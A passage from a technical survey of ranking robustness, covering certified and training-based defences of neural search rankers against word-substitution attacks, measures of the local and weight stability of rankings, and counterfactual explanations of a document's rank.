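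This guarantee can be stated in terms of pairs of documents. Suppose a document d ranks below K and only d changes. The other documents keep their scores, so d enters the top K exactly when it scores above the K-th document. A certificate therefore means that the smallest edit to d that moves it above the K-th document exceeds the budget. Overtaking a higher-ranked document never takes a smaller edit, so the same bound holds for d against every document in the top K.

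For K = 10 and a list of 100, the certificate covers 10 · 90 = 900 of the 4,950 pairs. Small edits may still reverse pairs within the top ten or among the other 90 documents. Because the ranker scores each document separately, the guarantee holds even if all 90 lower documents are edited at once. It can fail if the top ten are also edited, since the tenth document's score may then drop.

### From random synonyms to a certificate

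Wu and colleagues call their method CertDR. It replaces the original ranker with a smoothed one, for which the effect of an edit is easier to bound:

1. Make many random copies of each document by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of near-synonyms. The smoothed score is the average score of the copies, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Compare each word's set with the sets of its synonyms, and find the smallest share of words that two such sets have in common. If an author replaces two words whose sets overlap by at least 0.9, then at least 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 of the random copies are common to the old and new texts.
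3. Only the other 0.19 of the copies can make a difference. Each copy's score is at most 1, so the smoothed score can rise by at most 0.19. Call this limit the penalty.
4. Subtract the largest penalty of any document below rank K from the gap between the smoothed scores at ranks K and K + 1. If the result is positive, the list is certified.

Suppose the tenth document has a smoothed score of 0.80 and the eleventh has 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If each document has two replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.9, the penalty is 0.19, which leaves 0.11 of the gap. A third replaceable word in each document raises the penalty to 0.271 and leaves 0.029. A fourth raises it to 0.344, which exceeds the gap. Words without synonyms add nothing to the penalty.

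Computing the exact average over all copies is infeasible, so the researchers estimated it from 1,000 random copies and allowed for a sampling error of 0.086. A list with a result of 0.029 would therefore not receive a certificate, although the true value is positive. The guarantee holds with at least 95 percent probability.

The table gives the percentage of 200 test queries with a certified list. Duet is the same ranker that Raval and Verma tested.

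| Ranker and texts | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, documents | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duet, documents | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, documents | 15.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| BM25, passages | 12.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Duet, passages | 7.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, passages | 14.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

For BERT and K = 10, only 6 lists of documents and 19 lists of passages received a certificate. Some of the others may also withstand attack, because the method assumes the worst about how the ranker treats the copies that differ. Wu and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible without further knowledge of the ranker, but their proof uses an artificial ranker, and BERT may respond much less.

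For passages, BERT's rate doubles from K = 4 to K = 5. The certificate depends on the gap at one cut-off, and the fifth passage is often too close to the fourth to rule out a swap, even when the sixth is far behind the fifth.

Comparisons between rankers also depend on how each one maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. A steeper mapping can widen the gap at the cut-off without changing the penalty. Pairwise robustness does not change under an increasing transformation of the scores, so a difference in certified rates may partly reflect the mapping rather than robustness.

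The certificate applies only to the smoothed ranker, which ranks less well than the original. On MS MARCO documents, the mean reciprocal rank in the top ten (MRR@10) fell from 0.443 to 0.364. MRR@10 averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. Training the ranker on texts with random synonyms limited the loss. Without this training, MRR@10 was 0.226.

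The PRADA attack succeeded on 96.7 percent of attacked documents against ordinary BERT and 40.0 percent against CertDR. The CertDR result is compatible with its guarantee, because an attack can succeed by raising a document from rank 60 to rank 50 without moving it into the top ten. The comparison is biased towards CertDR, since its rate covers only the certified lists. If the test queries were the same as in the table, that rate comes from six lists.

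### Masking words instead of replacing them

CertDR requires the defender to know which synonyms an attacker might use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, drop this requirement by hiding words at random. Their budget allows any replacement words but limits how many words an attacker may change. The method has a similar structure:

1. Make random copies of each text that keep k of its T words and mask the rest, then average the scores of the copies.
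2. Suppose that an attacker changes R words. A copy that masks all R of them is the same as it would have been without the attack.
3. Calculate the share Δ of copies that keep at least one changed word. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k)/C(T, k).
4. Only these copies can raise the average score. If β is their average score after the attack, the increase is at most β · Δ. The list is certified if the gap between ranks K and K + 1 exceeds this amount.

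Masking 60 percent of a 50-word passage leaves 20 words in each copy. One changed word affects 40 percent of the copies, and two affect about 64 percent. With 90 percent masked, one changed word affects 10 percent of the copies.

The published theorem wrongly multiplies β · Δ by another factor, 1/C(T, k), because the proof counts the probability of a particular mask twice. The resulting bound is false for a two-word text. Suppose each copy keeps one word, the attacker changes one word, and the ranker gives a score of 1 to a copy that shows the new word and 0 to every other copy. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5, which equals β · Δ, but the published bound is only 0.25. For the 50-word passage, the extra factor divides the penalty by about 47 trillion, so almost any positive gap would pass.

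Another difficulty is that β depends on words the attacker has yet to choose. The published procedure estimates β by sampling, but a guarantee against every possible edit needs an upper limit, such as β = 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues say earlier work on images used this value.

They report that the method certifies 58 percent of queries for K = 10, compared with 9.5 percent for CertDR, and more than 20 percent of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30 percent of the text. These rates need recalculating because the published procedure uses the faulty formula. With β = 1, certifying 15 changed words in a passage of 50 would require a score gap of about 0.85, even with 90 percent of the words masked. Even with corrected rates, the comparison with CertDR would be difficult because one method's budget limits the number of changes and the other's limits the choice of words.

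The measured loss in ranking quality and the results against actual attacks do not depend on the theorem. With 60 percent masking, MRR@10 on MS MARCO passages fell only from 0.343 to 0.341, while CertDR scored 0.319. The drop was probably small because BERT learned to fill in masked words during its original training. However, the ranker must score many copies of every text, 50 to 200 in the experiments.

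In tests on the 2019 queries, masking 60 percent of the words lowered PRADA's success rate from 78.6 to 33.3 percent, and lowered the success rate of adding query words to the text from 92.9 to 33.3 percent. The paper labels these numbers "defense success" in its tables but discusses them as attack success. They match whole numbers out of 42, so each is based on few cases. As with any search result, a different attack might do better.

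### Wrong positions and fragile positions

A defence can also aim to make reversals harder without proving anything about each list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, separate two ways in which a document can fail:

- The natural ranking error is the share of documents that the ranker puts in the wrong position before any attack.
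- The boundary ranking error is the share of documents that are in the correct position but that an allowed edit can move across the boundary to the next position.

The robust ranking error is the share of documents that a ranker misplaces plus the share that it places correctly but an attacker could move. If a ranker misplaces 30 of 100 documents and an attacker could move 20 of the other 70, the robust ranking error is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

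For any document except the first, crossing the boundary means rising by at least one place. The boundary ranking error therefore counts the correctly placed documents for which the smallest edit that lifts them past the document directly above is within the budget. Unlike pairwise robustness, it depends on the true order. A misplaced document never counts towards it, even if a tiny edit would move that document, so a ranker could reduce its boundary error by ranking badly, and this is visible only in the sum.

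The natural error is very strict because it uses exact positions. If a ranker puts the worst of 100 documents first and keeps the others in the correct order, every document is in the wrong position and the natural error is 1. Yet only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 percent, are in the wrong order.

The true order of a long list is also usually unknown, because judges label only a few documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the boundary error with an upper bound that requires no labels: the share of documents whose position changes under at least one allowed edit. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for putting labelled documents in the wrong order and one for changes in the ranker's output after an attack. The attacked texts come from a search, so the second loss can miss edits that the search fails to find.

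The researchers tested the method on 1,000 MS MARCO queries and attacked nine passages in each list, one from each range of ten ranks below the top ten. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Training or defence | MRR@10 before the attack | MRR@10 after the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym replacements added | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
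| Attacked texts added | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| CertDR | 0.3202 | 0.3026 | 56.9% (certified lists only) |
| Perturbation-invariant training | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |

Adding altered texts to the training data made BERT more robust but slightly worse on the original passages. Perturbation-invariant training avoided this loss. The last row shows one of its three versions, which differ in how they compare the lists before and after an attack. Another version reached 0.3910 before the attack, a statistically significant improvement over standard training. This level of robustness therefore doesn't require worse performance on the original passages. However, giving too much weight to the attacked texts clearly lowered MRR@10 on the original passages and gained little robustness.

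Attack success is a poor way to compare undefended rankers because it is above 90 percent for all of them. After standard training, it was 95.1 percent for ConvKNRM (an older neural ranker), 92.1 percent for BERT and 90.3 percent for PROP (a language model pre-trained for retrieval). The damage to the ranking differed much more, with MRR@10 falling by 31 percent for ConvKNRM, 16 percent for BERT and 14 percent for PROP. A smaller budget would probably separate the success rates better.

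The training examples and the test used the same kind of attack, which favours the methods trained on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested only synonym replacement and left other attacks to future work, so the lower success rate may not hold for an author who inserts words or rewrites whole sentences.

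## From the order of a pair to a document's position in the list

Attacks on neural rankers usually count as successful if a document rises by one place, whichever document it overtakes. Some of these reversals hardly matter. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) gives the example of a race, where a winner who finishes 0.2 seconds ahead is hardly better than the runner-up, but one who finishes 20 seconds ahead clearly is. The paper proposes a measure for the position of one item, instead of the order of a pair, that ignores small moves among near-equals.

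### When a reversal is harmless

Campbell and Moskovitch invent a ranking of universities by their publications in artificial intelligence (AI) and computer systems. The top three score 39.2, 37.9 and 36.7, and the fourth scores 25.4. The leader drops to third if it loses four systems publications, but would have to lose 17 to drop to fourth. Campbell and Moskovitch call a group of items with nearly equal scores, like the top three, a dense region. A student with offers from several universities in one dense region could reasonably ignore their order and choose by location.

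The positions of two documents matter as well as their closeness in quality, because many decisions depend on a cut-off. *The General Stability of Ranking* gives the example of a university that admits the top ten applicants and gives scholarships to the top three. Swapping the first two applicants changes neither decision. Swapping the third and fourth changes who gets a scholarship, and swapping the tenth and eleventh changes who gets in. Near-ties at a cut-off deserve the most attention because they are easy to reverse and the reversal changes a decision.

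One way to handle near-ties at the cut-off is to lengthen the list. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, observe that many top-rated films in Netflix's data have almost the same average rating. Their method adds items to the top K when the scores around the cut-off are too close. If the list of scores moves by less than a chosen distance ε, the old and new sets still share at least K items. With two items and K = 1, the method returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2. Function A, from the comparison of averages, gave four documents scores of 18, 13, 12 and 2. For K = 2 and ε = 2, the method returns the top three documents instead of the top two.

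### The local stability of one item

Campbell and Moskovitch call a perturbation of an item's attributes a refinement. Anyone applying their measure chooses a tolerance k, the number of places the item may move before the move counts as significant, and a limit on how much each attribute may change in either direction. All perturbations within that limit count as reasonable changes. A perturbation is k-unstable if it moves the item more than k places up or down.

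A perturbation v belongs to the stable zone if every perturbation that is no larger than v in any attribute, ignoring signs, keeps the item within k places. The local stability of the item is

(volume of the reasonable changes in the stable zone) / (volume of all reasonable changes),

which lies between 0 and 1. The original definition describes the zone by its boundary, the set of smallest k-unstable perturbations, although, as with pairwise robustness, a smallest one need not exist.

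The earlier worked example had w = (3, 4), a higher document at (2, 3) scoring 18 and a lower one at (3, 1) scoring 13. Suppose that these two make up the whole list, k is 0, and each feature of the lower document can change by at most 1. The lower document overtakes when 3v₁ + 4v₂ exceeds 5. Because signs do not count, the stable zone is the diamond

3|v₁| + 4|v₂| ≤ 5,

which covers 5/6 of the square of reasonable changes, so the local stability is 0.83. If each feature can change by up to 2, it falls to 0.26, although the function and the documents are the same.

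At a local stability of 0.83, only about 4 percent of the reasonable changes reverse the order, not 17 percent, and all of them raise both features. The other changes outside the zone preserve the order, but would reverse it if their signs were different. The measure is therefore stricter than the probability that random noise would leave the item in place.

### The item k + 1 places away

The link to pairs requires that changing a document leave the order of the others intact. This holds whenever each document's score depends only on its own features, but it can fail for language models that read several passages together. Under this condition, a document rises by more than k places exactly when it overtakes the one k + 1 places above it, and falls by more than k places exactly when it drops below the one k + 1 places beneath it. Its local stability therefore depends on at most two pairs.

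Let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes either reversal. The smallest perturbation that reverses the item with the one above it gives the ordinary pairwise robustness, and the smallest that reverses it with the one below gives the smallest demotion. Every perturbation shorter than r keeps the item within k places, so r is the radius of the largest safe ball around the item. For a linear function, r is the smaller score gap divided by ‖w‖. The table gives r for function A, whose weight vector has length 5.

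| Document | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (score 18) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Second (score 13) | 0.2 | 2.2 | no limit |
| Third (score 12) | 0.2 | 1.2 | no limit |
| Fourth (score 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Allowing a move of one place multiplies the second document's radius by 11, because the only document two places away scores 11 points less than it does. The first document's radius grows only a little, because a change large enough to move it below the second document is almost large enough to move it below the third.

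The ball of radius r always lies inside the stable zone, because changing the signs of a perturbation's entries or shrinking them cannot make the perturbation longer. But the zone can extend well beyond the ball. In the diamond example with limits of 1, the ball has a radius of 1 and covers 79 percent of the reasonable changes, while the zone covers 83 percent.

The difference can be much larger for tree-based functions. Under the earlier function with two splits, a document at (4, 2) overtakes one at (6, 1) only if both of its features rise by more than 1. If these are the only two documents, any change to one feature alone is safe, however large, so the stable zone for k = 0 is a cross with infinitely long arms. With limits of 3 on each feature, the zone covers 56 percent of the reasonable changes, but the largest safe ball, with a radius of 1.41, covers only 17 percent.

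Campbell and Moskovitch prefer the zone because a ball requires a formula that combines changes in different attributes into one number, while the zone requires only that a larger change never counts for less than a smaller one. Unlike pairwise robustness, local stability does not depend on a feature's units, because changing them multiplies both volumes by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same. It depends instead on the limits set on reasonable changes, which can alter the result as much as units alter pairwise robustness.

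### Estimating the stable zone

Campbell and Moskovitch prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the boundary of the stable zone for every ranking function, unless every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems, can be solved in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the problem of counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Each variable becomes two attributes, one for true and one for false. The ranking function raises the item only if its attributes encode an assignment that makes the formula true, so each such assignment is a separate point on the boundary.

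The boundary can therefore be too long to write down. A formula over 40 variables whose only requirement is that the first be true has about 550 billion satisfying assignments. This does not prove that the volume ratio is hard to compute, but Campbell and Moskovitch expect that it is, because it resembles a volume problem known to be #P-hard. For linear functions, the zone is convex, and efficient methods exist for estimating its volume.

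Their algorithm for the general case, LStability, relies on sampling:

1. Draw random perturbations from the reasonable changes and keep the k-unstable ones. Ignoring signs, discard any that is at least as large as another in every attribute. The rest form an estimated boundary.
2. Draw new perturbations from inside this boundary and find the share p that are k-unstable.
3. If p is too high, add the new k-unstable perturbations to the boundary, sample further inside it, and check again.
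4. Once p is low enough, estimate the volume ratio from random draws.

The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With ln(1/δ)/(2η²) draws in step 2, the true share of k-unstable perturbations is at most p + η, with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which requires about 15,000 draws, and a zone passed the check only if p + η was at most 0.05. A zone that passes one such check is therefore at least 95 percent safe, with 95 percent confidence.

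The algorithm may repeat the check up to 20 times, and each repetition is another chance to accept a bad zone by luck. Dividing δ by 20 would restore the overall confidence but would require twice as many draws per check.

The guarantee also applies to the share of unsafe changes in the zone, not to the error in the stability value. In the diamond example with limits of 1, only about 4 percent of reasonable changes reverse the pair, so an empty boundary would meet the 5 percent requirement and give a stability of 1 instead of 0.83. An empty boundary is unlikely in practice, because the first 20,000 draws would include about 800 reversals. But an incomplete boundary always excludes too little, which makes items look more stable than they are.

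Because only the items k + 1 places away matter, the algorithm can test a perturbation by comparing three items instead of ranking the whole list again. In tests on artificial data, its running time hardly grew with the length of the list but grew exponentially with the number of attributes. The tests used at most ten attributes, and the algorithm may be too slow for rankers with 26 features, like those that Goren and colleagues used.

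### Basketball players and computer science departments

Campbell and Moskovitch first applied the measure to a learned ranking of basketball players. They took a sports website's list of the top 100 NBA players and trained boosted trees to reproduce it from each player's points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks for the 2023–24 season. They set the limit on reasonable changes to each statistic at about 5 percent of the largest difference between players.

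Nikola Jokić ranked first, but his local stability was only 0.02. This means that for 98 percent of the reasonable changes, some change no larger in any statistic would move him out of first place. One such change adds about 10 points to his 2,085 and removes 3 of his 976 rebounds and about one each of his assists, steals and blocks. Even for k = 2, his stability was only 0.36. No player in the top ten had a stability above 0.46 for k = 0, though most were stable within three places.

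Joel Embiid's rank was very unstable at every k tested, and tiny changes dropped him out of the top ten. He had played only 39 games because of injuries, while most of the other players had played more than 70, so his season totals resembled those of lower-ranked players. Campbell and Moskovitch conclude that the trees overfitted and reproduced his high rank only for totals almost identical to his own. This diagnosis of the learned function is plausible, but it does not show that the website's own ranking of Embiid or Jokić was fragile, since the website may have used other information.

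The second case was CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their publications. The study's version covers 188 universities and combines four fields in a weighted geometric mean. The limits were about 4 publications in AI and 1 in each of the other fields, with credit for each paper divided among its authors.

Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, in first and second place, were completely stable for k = 0. This can be checked from the published scores. More publications always raise the score, so only the extreme changes matter. Cutting all four of Carnegie Mellon's counts by their limits lowers its score from 19.53 to about 18.2, still well above Illinois's 15.39. Illinois's score can range from about 14.1 to 16.7, which stays between its neighbours' scores of 19.53 and 13.00.

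Lower places are less secure. The universities in fifth to eighth place score between 11.58 and 11.13, and Georgia Tech would fall from fifth to eighth if it lost one systems publication. Stanford, in sixth place, has a stability of almost zero for k = 0, 0.29 for k = 1 and 0.83 for k = 2. For k = 3, every university in the top ten has a stability above one half, and for k = 5, all ten are completely stable.

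Such jumps can indicate how far a dense region extends. Campbell and Moskovitch estimate an item's stability for each k, separate the large increases from the small ones, and return the first k with a large increase. Their method gave the intended answer for all 100 items in an artificial data set. For Stanford it returned k = 1, although the larger jump comes at k = 2, which would add the University of Washington to the group.

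### Changing the weights instead of the item

Local stability concerns changes to an item under a fixed ranking function. In 2018, Asudeh and colleagues studied changes to the weights of a linear function instead, with the items fixed. They defined a ranking's stability as the share of possible weights that produce exactly that order. A low value may be a sign that someone chose the weights to get a particular result.

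An example in *The General Stability of Ranking* shows how demanding an exact match is. Six job candidates have scores for aptitude and experience: A (100, 98), B (90, 97), C (90, 86), D (81, 94), E (77, 88) and F (90, 76). The order from A to F holds only if aptitude has between 47.1 and 48 percent of the weight, which gives a stability of about 0.012. Just below that range, C and D swap, and just above it, E and F swap. But A stays first and B second unless experience has no weight.

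General stability, the paper's alternative, gives partial credit to similar rankings. It is the average of e^(−distance) over all possible weight vectors, where the distance measures how much each vector's ranking differs from the original. The user chooses the distance measure, which can count changes near the top more heavily or consider only certain decisions. This choice plays the same role for a whole ranking as the tolerance k does for one item.

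A ranking's measured stability can depend greatly on how changes in order are counted. In a ranking of 30 universities by eight attributes, only ten of two million random weight vectors reproduced the exact order, a stability of 0.000005. The general stability was 0.9933 when changes were measured with a distance that gives most weight to the top positions. The original top five all stayed in the top five for 69 percent of the weight vectors, and at least four did so for 98 percent.

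A ranking can be stable under changed data but unstable under changed weights, or the reverse. Campbell and Moskovitch generated a list with several dense regions and ranked the items by the sum of two attributes. The ranking's stability was 0.03 by the 2018 measure, because new weights easily reorder items within a dense region. Its local stability averaged 0.45 when k covered each item's dense region.

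In a second list of ten items, each item exceeded the next by 1 in both attributes. Only negative or all-zero weights can reverse such a pair, so the ranking is perfectly stable by the 2018 measure. But the local stability of each item was at most 0.08 for any k that did not cover the whole list.

That low figure depends heavily on the limits on how much each attribute can change. Neighbours in this list are 2 points apart. If each attribute can change by at most 1, an item can at most tie with its neighbour, and its local stability is 1 even for k = 0. Lowering it to 0.08 requires a limit of 5 for k = 0 and 10 for k = 1, and 10 is more than the 9 units that separate the first item from the last. The example proves that resistance to new weights does not protect a list against changes in the data, but it does not show that realistic errors would disturb this list.

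### Smallest changes as explanations

*CREDENCE*, the tool mentioned earlier that explains a document's rank by what would demote it, gives what is known as a counterfactual explanation. It finds the fewest sentences whose removal would push a document d out of the top K. If S is a set of sentences and d∖S is the document without them, the problem is to find

min |S| such that rank(d∖S) > K.

Since only d changes, it has to fall below the document originally at rank K + 1. This is therefore the same minimisation as in pairwise robustness, except that it demotes a document instead of promoting one and measures the change by a count of sentences instead of a norm.

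The tool tries removing each sentence alone, then every pair, then larger sets. At each size, it starts with the sentences that contain the most query words. The first set whose removal lowers the document far enough is therefore a smallest one. In the demonstration, a false article about vaccines ranked third for the query "covid outbreak". Removing its first and last sentences, the only ones with both query words, lowered it to 11th, out of the top ten.

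This value is exact, unlike the upper bounds from attacks that edit words, because a document has far fewer sentences than possible word changes. The search still becomes slow if the answer is large. For a document of 20 sentences, it may have to test 21,699 sets to find one that contains five sentences.

Other methods do not guarantee the smallest change. In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) ask which missing words keep a document out of the top K. They train a simple classifier to imitate the ranker's cut-off, then search for added words that change the classifier's output. The size of the change is one term in a weighted sum, so the result depends on that term's weight.

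For monoT5 on short passages, the better version of the method added 13 words on average and raised the document's rank in 82 percent of cases. This success rate counts any rise, even one that leaves the document outside the top K. Attacks that inserted one word raised up to 65 percent of documents under the same type of ranker, though on different queries. Many of the method's explanations therefore probably contain far more words than necessary.

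In recommender systems, one can also change the user's profile, which corresponds to moving the query instead of a document. Zhou, He and colleagues (2021), in *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual*, look for a small change in a user's recorded interests that would reverse the order of two products. They penalise both the size of the change and the number of interests it affects, because explanations with fewer parts are easier to understand.

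They also tested whether such changes identify what users care about, by comparing the altered interests with the features that users had mentioned in reviews. On a data set of music purchases, the agreement (NDCG) was 0.58, compared with 0.04 for perturbations designed to do the most damage to the whole ranking. The penalty on the number of altered interests may explain part of this difference, since each user's reviews mention only a few features.
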